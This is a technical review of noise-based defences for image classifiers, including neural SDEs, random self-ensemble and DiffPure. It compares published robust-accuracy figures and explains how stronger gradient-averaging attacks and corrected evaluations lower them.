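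Hsieh and colleagues call the changes $\ell_2$-limited in the caption but describe an $\ell_\infty$ attack in the text. On CIFAR-10, if the limit is $\ell_\infty$, the same number on the horizontal axis allows a change up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times longer in $\ell_2$ norm. They also mention no averaging of gradients over Brownian paths, so each PGD step probably followed the gradient of a single path. They repeat the claim of greater resistance in the abstract of the 2020 conference version without giving numbers.

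Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on this classifier with averaged gradients. Its accuracy under such an attack is therefore unknown.

The closest available check comes from Wang and colleagues, who added Gaussian noise to every block of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network. After natural training, the noisy network classified 92.59% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. A 20-step attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Under the same attack, an ensemble of two such networks classified 0.02% of images correctly and an ensemble of five classified 0.03%, or two and three images out of 10,000.

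Wang and colleagues ran this test to look for gradient masking. If their noise had hidden the gradients, the attack should have failed, but it succeeded. The test also shows that noise of this strength gives a naturally trained network no useful protection at 8/255.

The result from Wang and colleagues doesn't refute the curves of Liu and colleagues, because it used additive noise, and a network with no accuracy left at an attack size of 8/255 may still be more accurate than its noise-free counterpart at 1/255. But the result makes it unlikely that moderate noise can replace adversarial training at the attack sizes people normally test.

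### From 85% to zero with the same defence

When a classifier's defence is to add noise to its input, its measured robustness can fall a long way as the attack improves. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) first tests an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. This attacker looks for the smallest change to each image that fools an ordinary network, and reduces that network's accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to the altered images before classifying them restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

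Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise all defended about equally well at the best strength, and so did deterministic compression of the image. The amount of distortion mattered much more than its type. This suggests the defence works because the smallest change that fools the classifier leaves the image just across a class boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back.

An attacker can respond by moving the image further across the decision boundary, and doesn't need to know which noise the defender chose. Dziedzic and Krishnan built attacks against a network with Laplace noise and tested the resulting images on several defences. Accuracy fell to 46.7% with Laplace noise, 39.2% with uniform noise and 23.8% with Gaussian noise.

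In one test, the attacker ran each candidate image through the noisy network many times and counted it as a success only if the most frequent label was wrong. With enough runs and attack steps, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. It stayed at about 40% or higher when the attacker optimised against only one noise draw.

The 0% figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the change to the input small by penalising its size, without imposing a fixed limit. So the figure can't be compared directly with a robust accuracy at 8/255, though it does show that this noise does not prevent adversarial examples.

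### Noise throughout the network

Random self-ensemble, a 2017 method that puts a noise layer before every convolution, was more robust. Its designers trained the network with the noise, which Dziedzic and Krishnan found essential. In their example, which puts noise on the weights, adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to an already trained network did not hurt accuracy but gave no robustness, and 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. When they trained with the noise, they could raise the standard deviation to 0.07 and gain some robustness, but accuracy on clean inputs fell.

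Averaging ten gradients per PGD step lowered random self-ensemble's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and averaging more gradients brought smaller and smaller further drops. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the network randomises its gradients and that averaging only partly overcomes this randomness. The remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, or the attack may need a different loss, smaller steps or far more samples.

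Dziedzic and Krishnan also tried the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class and moves along the edge of a class region to find an adversarial image closer to the original. It failed against random self-ensemble. At first, only about 20% of its starting images were still adversarial when the network classified them again. They therefore repeated the initialisation until every image in a batch was adversarial, but a similar problem arose during the search because the class boundary shifts with each noise draw. The attack failed because it is a deterministic attack run on a random classifier, so its failure is very little evidence of robustness.

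Combining noise with adversarial training gave better results overall than using either alone, and did at least as well in most individual comparisons, including those with averaged gradients. Adversarial training without noise beat random self-ensemble under PGD but lost to it under the Carlini–Wagner attack, probably because adversarial training had prepared its network for PGD in particular.

Parametric noise injection, Rakin and colleagues' method of learning the noise level during training, did less well. Even when combined with adversarial training, it was only as robust as adversarial training alone for most sizes of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that learning the noise level in random self-ensemble usually made the noise too small and the network much less robust, so they had to tune the level by hand.

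### What noise adds to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report the most informative measurements, because several of their comparisons separate noise from its side effects. They trained every network adversarially on 10-step attacks, then tested it with 20-step attacks at 8/255. For noisy networks, they averaged the gradients over five runs. In the table, each ensemble's weight count is the sum over its members.

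| Adversarially trained network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 | 75.11% | 46.03% |
| Two ResNet20s, no noise | 0.54 | 75.75% | 47.28% |
| ResNet44 | 0.66 | 78.89% | 48.85% |
| WRN-14-2, a wider network | 0.69 | 78.37% | 48.85% |
| ResNet20 with noise | 0.27 | 77.21% | 49.06% |
| Two ResNet20s with noise | 0.54 | 80.34% | 50.06% |
| ResNet20 and ResNet44, no noise | 0.93 | 77.92% | 51.47% |
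| Five ResNet20s with noise | 1.35 | 82.52% | 51.48% |

Adding noise to a single ResNet20 raised its robust accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding a second copy without noise raised it by only 1.3 points, or 1.8 if the two copies were trained separately. An ensemble of two noisy copies was 2.2 to 2.8 points more accurate than an ensemble of two noise-free copies, so the noise contributes something beyond ensemble size.

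Extra weights don't explain the gain either. The single noisy ResNet20 slightly outscored two noise-free networks with about two and a half times as many weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, two noisy ResNet20s reached 26.25%, slightly above ResNet44's 25.81%.

Under the strongest attack Wang and colleagues used, five noisy copies scored 51.48%, but their own noise-free combination of ResNet20 and ResNet44 scored 51.47% with fewer weights. Their conclusion that noisy ensembles are much more accurate than standard ones therefore doesn't hold for this attack. The five noisy copies did have better clean accuracy, by 4.6 points, and did better under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 67.73% against 61.77%.

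Each of the five copies has its own weights and its own noise draw, so averaging them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra draws. Averaging five runs of one noisy network would isolate it, but Wang and colleagues don't report that.

### How much of the gain is better clean accuracy

Noise raised both clean and robust accuracy. A classifier that gets more clean images right has more correct classifications that can survive an attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share that survived. That share is 61% for ResNet20, 64% for the noisy ResNet20 and 62% for the five noisy copies.

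If the noisy ResNet20 had kept the same share of its clean accuracy under attack as the plain one, its robust accuracy would have been 47.3%. Its higher clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 1.3 of the 3.0 points gained, and for the five copies, higher clean accuracy accounts for about 4.5 of the 5.5 points. These figures don't prove what caused the gains, but they are consistent with the idea that noise makes adversarial training generalise better. The noise would then be acting mainly as regularisation, as it also seems to do on damaged images.

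The gain shrinks in deeper networks:

| Base network | Robust accuracy without noise | With noise, two copies | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 46.03% | 50.06% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| ResNet44 | 48.85% | 51.86% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ResNet110 | 52.02% | 53.03% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For ResNet110, doubling the network and adding noise raised accuracy by one point in total. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points from sampling alone, and retraining the network would add more variation. A one-point gain from a single comparison is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

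At the largest size, Wang and colleagues compared a noisy wide network with TRADES, a deterministic method that trades clean accuracy against robustness during training. The two had nearly the same robust accuracy, 56.60% and 56.61%, and the noisy network was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. Combining it with two noisy ResNet110s in a larger ensemble raised robust accuracy to 57.94%, which Wang and colleagues presented as a new best result.

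None of these figures is comparable with the current entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. RobustBench evaluates defences with AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test for a deterministic network than 20 steps of one attack. However, the earlier experiments with random transformations showed that AutoAttack can be a poor test for a random network.

### Whether five gradient samples are enough

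The three-point gain from noise could still reflect an attack that was too weak. This would overstate the robustness of only the noisy networks, because the attacker can compute exact gradients for a deterministic network.

The attack computed 100 gradients per image, from five runs at each of 20 steps. The step size was 2/255, so a pixel could reach the maximum allowed change in four steps. An attack with many small steps averages out the noise across steps, but steps this large leave little room for that.

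Whether five runs are enough depends on how noisy the gradients are, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. If the noise in one gradient is 1.2 times as long as the mean gradient, about the ratio implied by the earlier measurements on a network with noisy inputs, the average of five gradients has a cosine of 0.88 with the true direction, which is plenty. If the ratio is 5, the cosine is only 0.41.

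Under natural training, the attack succeeded on practically every image, which suggests that the ratio of gradient noise to mean gradient is low. But naturally trained networks are so fragile that even a poor gradient may be enough for an attack to succeed. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which shrinks the mean gradient but need not shrink the noise. The ratio could therefore be higher in the adversarially trained networks, which are the ones that showed the gain.

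The size of the gain under different attacks gives some reason for doubt:

| Attack | ResNet20 | ResNet20 with noise | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 50 steps | 58.73% | 65.69% | 7.0 |
| One gradient step | 50.89% | 55.35% | 4.5 |
| 20 gradient steps | 46.03% | 49.06% | 3.0 |

The robustness gain shrinks as the attacks get stronger. Three attacks are too few to establish a trend, and the gain may well level off above zero, but disrupted gradients would produce this pattern.

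Other results suggest instead that the noisy copies' gradients remained useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues built adversarial images against the plain ResNet20 and gave them to the five noisy copies, which classified 62.99% correctly, compared with 51.48% under direct attack. If noise had made the copies' own gradients useless, the transferred images might have done more damage than the direct ones.

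Attacking with more computation would settle much of this. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which evaluates a different kind of defence, uses 200 steps with 20 samples each, or 4,000 gradients per image. That is forty times as many as Wang and colleagues used in their 2019 attack. If using ten samples instead of one lowers random self-ensemble's accuracy by about 10%, a fall a third that size would erase the three-point advantage.

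### A feature-level test with the noise switched off

A later method lets researchers separate noise during training from noise at prediction. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each feature. The classifier adds Gaussian noise of that spread to the mean, and a small network predicts the class from the result.

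A penalty during training pulls the noisy features towards a standard Gaussian distribution. This stops the encoder from making the noise negligible, as happened to the learned noise levels in parametric noise injection. Addepalli and colleagues also used adversarial training, holding the noise draw fixed through each ten-step attack. They added adversarial weight perturbation, which changes the weights, as well as the image, to increase the loss. Their strongest baseline uses adversarial weight perturbation without the noise.

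They attacked each network with six methods at 8/255, running 100 steps of each, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all six. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with weight perturbation | 80.58% | 49.80% |
| Noisy features in training, noise off at prediction | 80.51% | 50.64% |
| Noisy features, vote over 100 draws at prediction | 77.68% | 51.00% |

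Robust accuracy was 1.2 points above the baseline with noise at twice the training strength, and 0.8 points above it with the noise switched off. The noise therefore added 0.4 points of robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, which is a poor trade-off unless the votes serve another purpose. On CIFAR-100, the vote left robust accuracy unchanged at 25.57% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.86% to 47.50%.

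Addepalli and colleagues also aim to let the classifier decline to answer when the votes disagree. They report that this raises robust accuracy to 56.16%, against 53.01% for the baseline with a confidence threshold. These percentages exclude images that the classifier rejected and never got wrong. Of all test images, the noisy classifier accepted and correctly classified 43.16% under every attack, slightly less than the baseline's 44.06%. Its robust accuracy was higher because it gave wrong answers on fewer images, 33.69% against the baseline's 39.05%.

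The robustness seems reasonably well tested. Averaging gradients over noise draws was no stronger than ordinary PGD, and neither 1,000 steps nor ten random restarts changed the result much. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. The gradients are probably not very noisy, because the noise enters only a few layers before the end of the network. A neural SDE adds noise throughout its depth, so it would need its own test.

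### Recent stochastic defences

Injected noise has repeatedly raised robust accuracy by two or three points. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tests a denoiser-based defence with and without Gaussian noise, using PGD with averaged gradients. On CIFAR-10, the noise raised robust accuracy from 65.31% to 67.53% at 8/255, and from 81.04% to 84.38% under an $\ell_2$ attack of length 0.5. Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of about one point or less, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. As in the work of Wang and colleagues, most of the robustness was present without the noise.

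Ye and colleagues report larger numbers for their 2026 defence, but, as described earlier, a gradient-free attack was more effective against it than one that averages gradients. Because the network was designed to resist gradient averaging, its accuracy under that attack is the least informative number.

An attacker who sees only the network's outputs can also average out the noise, given enough queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack averages up to ten outputs for each candidate image before deciding whether to keep it. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, it fooled one earlier randomised defence almost 80% of the time and two others about 70% of the time.

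### Random corruption and optimised attacks

Some later work on stochastic classifiers uses "adversarial" for random damage. In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) built a continuous-time classifier from a model of firing neurons. Each pixel sets the starting state of one neuron, and training adjusts the equation so that every image of a class settles into a chosen final pattern, called an attractor. The noise is multiplicative and fades as the state approaches any attractor, so different runs end in the same place.

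On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy was 97.2% without noise and between 97.2% and 98.0% with it. Chicchi and colleagues also tested two "random adversarial attacks". One replaces a share of the pixels with random values, and the other adds an independent random amount between $-p$ and $p$ to every pixel. The noisy classifiers lost accuracy more slowly as either attack got stronger, and increasing their noise helped further until training stopped converging.

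This is a real result about corrupted inputs. Neither test looks for a harmful direction, however, and in a high-dimensional image that makes an enormous difference. Take a linear score that gives all $d$ pixels weights of equal size $g$ and either sign. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $d\,\varepsilon g$. Independent uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mostly cancels out and changes the score with a standard deviation of

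$$\varepsilon g\sqrt{d/3}.$$

The attack is stronger than random noise of the same range by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which is about 48 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 96 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise would have to range over about ±3, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, to match an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker, and real networks are not linear, but the calculation explains why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a change too small to see.

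In their other experiment, on 7 × 7 images of the letters A, B and C, Chicchi and colleagues replaced 20% of the pixels at random in the training data. Their attack also replaces pixels, so the classifier had already been trained on the same kind of damage.

*Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024), a study of electrical signals, includes both kinds of test. The researchers injected known waveforms into a building's wiring and turned the sensor readings into spectrograms, which are images of a signal's frequencies over time. The classifier sorts the spectrograms into 16 classes. The researchers made a neural SDE version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, by adding shaped noise at its skip connections.

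The neural SDE's noise lowered test accuracy from 87.20% to 82.88%. With random noise added to the input, the neural SDE version did better than the original at six of eight noise levels, worse at one and equally well at one. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it scored 40.62% and the original scored 25.00%.

The optimised attack was APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. At an $\ell_2$ attack size of 0.05, the original network had 0% accuracy and the neural SDE had 21.88%. At 0.1, the neural SDE had 3.12%, below the 6.25% expected from random guessing among 16 classes, so its advantage had gone. At 0.15, both had 0%. The description includes no averaging of gradients.

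The sample also looks very small. Every robustness figure in the study is a multiple of 1/32, to within rounding, which suggests that each test used a single batch of 32 spectrograms. If so, 21.88% is seven correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 39%, and the lead at a noise level of 0.25 is thirteen correct answers against eight. The neural SDE scored higher with slight input noise, at 87.50%, than on the clean test set, which is more likely due to the small sample than to a benefit from the noise.

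### The attacks side by side

The table lists results from the main adversarial tests. Unless otherwise noted, they are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255.

| Model | Training | Attack | Gradient samples per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural SDE (Liu and colleagues) | natural | PGD, several sizes | no averaging mentioned | curves above the neural ODE's |
| ResNet20 with noise (Wang and colleagues) | natural | 20 steps | not stated | 0% |
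| Noise on the input (Dziedzic and Krishnan) | natural | Carlini–Wagner, no fixed limit | many noisy runs | 0% |
| Random self-ensemble (Dziedzic and Krishnan) | natural, with noise | PGD | 10 | about 10% lower than under ordinary PGD |
| Spectrogram neural SDE (*Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*) | natural, with noise | APGD-CE, $\ell_2$ size 0.05 | no averaging mentioned | 21.88%, against 0% without noise |
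| ResNet20 without noise (Wang and colleagues) | adversarial | 20 steps | not needed | 46.03% |
| ResNet20 with noise (Wang and colleagues) | adversarial | 20 steps | 5 | 49.06% |
| Five ResNet20s with noise (Wang and colleagues) | adversarial | 20 steps | 5 | 51.48% |
| Noisy features, noise off at prediction (Addepalli and colleagues) | adversarial | worst of six, 100 steps each | not needed | 50.64% |
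| Noisy features, vote over 100 draws (Addepalli and colleagues) | adversarial | worst of six, 100 steps each | averaging no stronger in a separate test | 51.00% |

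## Evidence from diffusion purification

Nobody appears to have attacked the 2019 neural SDE classifier with averaged gradients. The closest substitute is evidence from diffusion purification, a defence that cleans up the image by solving an SDE and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly attacked this defence with averaged gradients computed through the solver. Its accuracy on much the same test has fallen from about 71% to below 50%, and the experiments show fairly well which changes in the attack caused the fall.

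### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, the version that later work has tested most and the one in the earlier comparison of fixed and fresh noise. Its diffusion model is a network trained to generate images by gradually removing noise. Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. DiffPure classifies an image $x$ in three steps:

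1. Add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ up to a chosen level $t^*$:
$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds}.$$
2. Solve the reverse-time SDE from $t^*$ back to 0:
$$d\hat x = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat x + 2\,s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar B.$$
3. Give the result $\hat x(0)$ to the classifier.

The function $\beta(t)$ is a fixed noise schedule, and $\bar B$ is Brownian motion run backwards in time. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*=0.1$ and take 100 Euler–Maruyama steps of size 0.001.

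With the usual schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90. Step 1 then scales the pixel values, which run from −1 to 1, down by 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An 8/255 attack can change each value by at most 0.063 on this scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, and describe the perturbation as "washed out". But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the distributions become close enough to hide the perturbation. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an $\ell_2$ length of 3.5 on this scale. After step 1, the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image are centred about ten standard deviations apart along the perturbation. The noise hides the change at any one pixel but not the pattern across all 3,072 values, so the defence depends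 on the score network to remove that pattern.

DiffPure differs from a neural SDE classifier in several ways. Its drift comes from a network trained to model images, without labels or adversarial examples, whereas a neural SDE's drift is trained to classify. It adds noise to the pixels, before any trained layer can enlarge the attack. The noise is additive and follows a fixed schedule, so training can't shrink it. DiffPure also normally classifies a single purified copy instead of averaging several runs. The classifier it protects was trained only on clean images, and AutoAttack reduced that classifier's accuracy to 0% without purification.

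### From 71% to below 50%

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients per step. Robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 was 70.64%, more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% with a 50-layer residual network, three points higher than with adversarial training.

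Backpropagating through 100 steps of a large score network takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure was originally evaluated with gradients from the stochastic adjoint method, which introduces numerical errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the effect of these errors by comparing adjoint gradients with gradients from a "surrogate" purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 gradient samples, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate's, even though the surrogate's gradients are only approximate.

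Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a deterministic defence that adds a neural ODE, designed to settle at stable points, to a classifier. Without the neural ODE, the classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding it appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients, but the figure was 49.28% when the attacker used direct backpropagation. The neural ODE had therefore made the classifier slightly less robust, although this could not be seen from the attack with adjoint gradients.

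A cruder shortcut computes the gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original image, without differentiating through the purifier. Hill and colleagues used this as their main attack on their own purification defence, a forerunner of DiffPure, and the defence kept 54.90% accuracy. That figure may well be too high, because the same shortcut left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests.

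*DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness as the obstacles to attacking such defences. Later attackers reduced memory use by storing only some intermediate states and recomputing the rest, which gives exact gradients. One version of DiffPure originally scored 71.29%. Lee and Kim reduced this to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83% using full gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind the 2019 neural SDE) also used exact gradients in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). On 1,024 images, 20 steps of PGD left 69.04% accuracy with one gradient sample per step and 55.96% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 samples per step, accuracy was 48.93%.

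Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all noise draws can weaken an attack. An image may be vulnerable on some draws and safe on others, and gradients from the safe draws can pull the average in an unhelpful direction. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. They also count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly on every one of several draws.

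In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in how earlier attacks had computed gradients. They reran the attacks with corrected code and scored the results both by the strict rule and by majority vote. The table compares the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last three rows use a larger classifier than the others.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient samples | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
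|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 20 | one draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, surrogate gradients | 20 | one draw | 46.84% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, exact gradients | 20 | one draw | 48.93% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | *DiffHammer* | 10 | all 10 draws correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, exact gradients | 10 | all 10 draws correct | 17.19% |
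| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, exact gradients | 10 | majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |

Accuracy under single-draw scoring has barely changed since 2023. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05% with this scoring, using only ten attack steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also treats the original 70.64% as an overestimate. Most of the later drop to 17% comes from stricter scoring.

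Under the strict rule, the attack checks ten draws at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so an image may have to be classified correctly 1,000 times in a row. Even with a 0.2% chance of error per draw, the image would usually count as a failure, so the result is weak evidence about the averaged prediction. Stopping at the first wrong majority vote causes the same problem to a lesser degree, and Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure was more robust when the vote used more draws. But more gradient samples might strengthen the attack, so 39.45% could be too high or too low for the mean classifier.

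Kassis and colleagues conclude that *DiffHammer*'s selective approach brings no benefit once the gradients are exact. Under majority voting, it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than the standard attack, or three images out of 256. Under the strict rule, where a single wrong draw counts as a failure, accuracy was 10.16% under *DiffHammer* and 17.19% under the standard attack. They attribute that difference to chance, but it is more than twice its standard error, and an attack that targets vulnerable draws should do well under this rule.

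Missing gradients can have a much larger effect than the choice of attack. MimicDiffusion, a later purification method, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The guidance contains a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. When Kassis and colleagues included these derivatives, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 draws.

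They also tried an attack without the 8/255 limit. It learns filters for each image that change neighbouring pixels together, and a measure of perceptual similarity keeps the result close to the original. With 128 gradient samples, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% under a majority vote over 128 draws. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy was 0.78%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% under the same kind of attack, with 20 gradient samples, for a DiffPure variant built on another diffusion model, though its own purification method remained substantially more robust. These figures aren't comparable with accuracies at 8/255, but they show that even a large vote doesn't protect DiffPure against every change that a person would overlook.

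### How AutoAttack accepted weak examples

AutoAttack's results also suggested that it could overestimate robustness. Nie and colleagues noticed that its standard mode sometimes lowered DiffPure's accuracy more than its mode for random networks did, so they ran both and reported the lower accuracy. Lee and Kim found that accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD.

Liu, Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how AutoAttack chooses its final image. AutoAttack runs several attacks and keeps either the original image or one of the altered versions. It treats an image as adversarial after a single wrong prediction. That is enough for a deterministic network, but with a random network, the attack may accept an image that the network usually classifies correctly, because one random draw produced an error, and stop searching for a better one.

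If an altered image fools the network on only 5% of noise draws, an attack that checks it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error and accepting the image. The evaluator then classifies the image with fresh noise, and 95% of the time it gets the right answer and records the network as robust on that image. The network can also be recorded as robust on an image that was never attacked, because AutoAttack may leave a clean image unaltered if an unlucky draw misclassifies it.

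This error makes the network look more robust, whereas the accidental errors discussed earlier made it look less robust because the evaluator counted them as successful attacks. Here the error only determines which image the attack keeps, and the evaluator then tests that image again.

They fix this by classifying each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered robust accuracy on DiffPure from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% from their 20-step PGD attack. On another purifier, it fell from 57.81% to 46.88%. Exact gradients account for about eight points of DiffPure's fall from the original 70.64%, and the repaired selection accounts for about six. This split is approximate because the two studies used different numbers of images.

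Kassis and colleagues describe the repair differently, as a rule that counts an attack as successful if any of 20 purified copies is misclassified. Their own figure under that rule is 30.86%, which they present as a 25-point improvement over the repaired attack. Much of the difference may come from the scoring rule rather than better gradients.

### Randomness or denoising

DiffPure could owe its remaining robustness to the purifier, if it moves attacked images back towards ordinary ones, or to the attacker's ignorance of the noise draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared attackers who knew different parts of the noise used at prediction. They ran this test on a purifier with a smaller score network than DiffPure's:

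| Noise that the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added in step 1 | 45.41% |
| Noise in the reverse SDE | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

About 30 of the 47 points disappeared when the attacker knew every random draw. A second purifier, which adds noise in step 1 but solves a deterministic equation afterward, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that first draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that these defences rely mainly on randomness and are weak at removing adversarial perturbations. The first purifier's remaining 16.80% is above the unprotected classifier's 0%, so denoising contributes something.

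The other 30 points may still be real robustness, because an attacker who knows the noise attacks one deterministic path, and the mean classifier may be more robust than any of its paths. Randomized smoothing would probably fail the same test, because its base classifier can be fragile on each noisy copy even though the vote over many copies has a certificate. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over noise may smooth the loss even when the loss for each draw is rough, but they argue that DiffPure predicts from one draw and so doesn't use the average. The 39.45% under majority voting suggests that the averaged prediction has some robustness of its own, although that figure comes from a different purifier and classifier.

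They also let an attacker average over 128 known sets of noise. The resulting perturbations raised the loss much less than perturbations made for a single known set. They take this as evidence that no single direction works against every set of noise. But they tested only a one-step attack on 128 images, and an attack with many steps might find a perturbation that works against most sets.

When Nie and colleagues replaced the purifier's reverse SDE with its deterministic equivalent, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, which seemed to show a large benefit from the extra noise. Using exact gradients, Liu, Liu and colleagues found a gap of only five points (47.27% against 42.19%), and for a third diffusion model the gap was two points. Both versions still add noise in step 1, and the two studies use different score networks. Even so, much of the original 31-point gap probably arose because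 the adjoint attack worked poorly against the SDE.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then tried to improve each source of robustness separately. To strengthen the denoising, they trained the diffusion model on images that contained adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under the 200-step attack. In their tests, the training also improved accuracy when the attacker knew every noise draw, so the gain didn't depend on hiding the noise.

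Adding more noise to the reverse process raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. The extra noise was meant to make the attacker's gradients more variable. This would weaken an attack that uses ten samples per step even if the classifier were no harder to fool, so the gain needs testing with more samples.

### What carries over to noise inside a classifier

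The lessons about gradients apply directly to neural SDEs, where exact backpropagation is usually practical. The 2019 classifier is also a very small network, so attacking it would take far less computation than attacking a purifier. Liu, Liu and colleagues needed about five hours on four GPUs to attack 1,024 purified images with ten gradient samples per step.

An attacker who does recompute states to save memory must use the same times and noise in the forward and backward passes. Kassis and colleagues found that the torchsde library rounds time values, which can make the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different times. They report that replaying the wrong noise matters little in DiffPure. Its noise is additive, so the derivative of a solver step does not depend on the random draw. With multiplicative noise the derivative does depend on the draw, so replaying a different one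 would give the gradient of a different path.

AutoAttack's selection error can affect any network that uses randomness at prediction time. The known-noise test is easy to repeat on a neural SDE by fixing one Brownian path and giving it to the attacker. If accuracy stayed about as high as it does under attacks that use averaged gradients, the trained drift would be robust on individual paths. A large fall in accuracy would mean that the robustness depended on averaging or on hiding the path. The neural SDE evaluations described earlier do not include this test.

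DiffPure's accuracy figures do not carry over to neural SDE classifiers. DiffPure's robustness with a naturally trained classifier depends on a large network trained to remove heavy pixel noise, and a neural SDE has no such component. When Wang and colleagues put noise inside naturally trained residual networks in 2019, accuracy under an 8/255 attack fell almost to zero.

Purification makes adversarially trained classifiers less robust, whereas internal noise was reported to make them more robust. When Lee and Kim put a purifier in front of one such classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% at $t^*=0.1$ and to 52.97% at twice that noise level. Noise inside an adversarially trained ResNet20 appeared to add three points. The two kinds of noise may have different effects, but the attacks also differed. Lee and Kim averaged 20 gradients at each of 200 steps, while the attack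 on the ResNet20 used five at each of 20.
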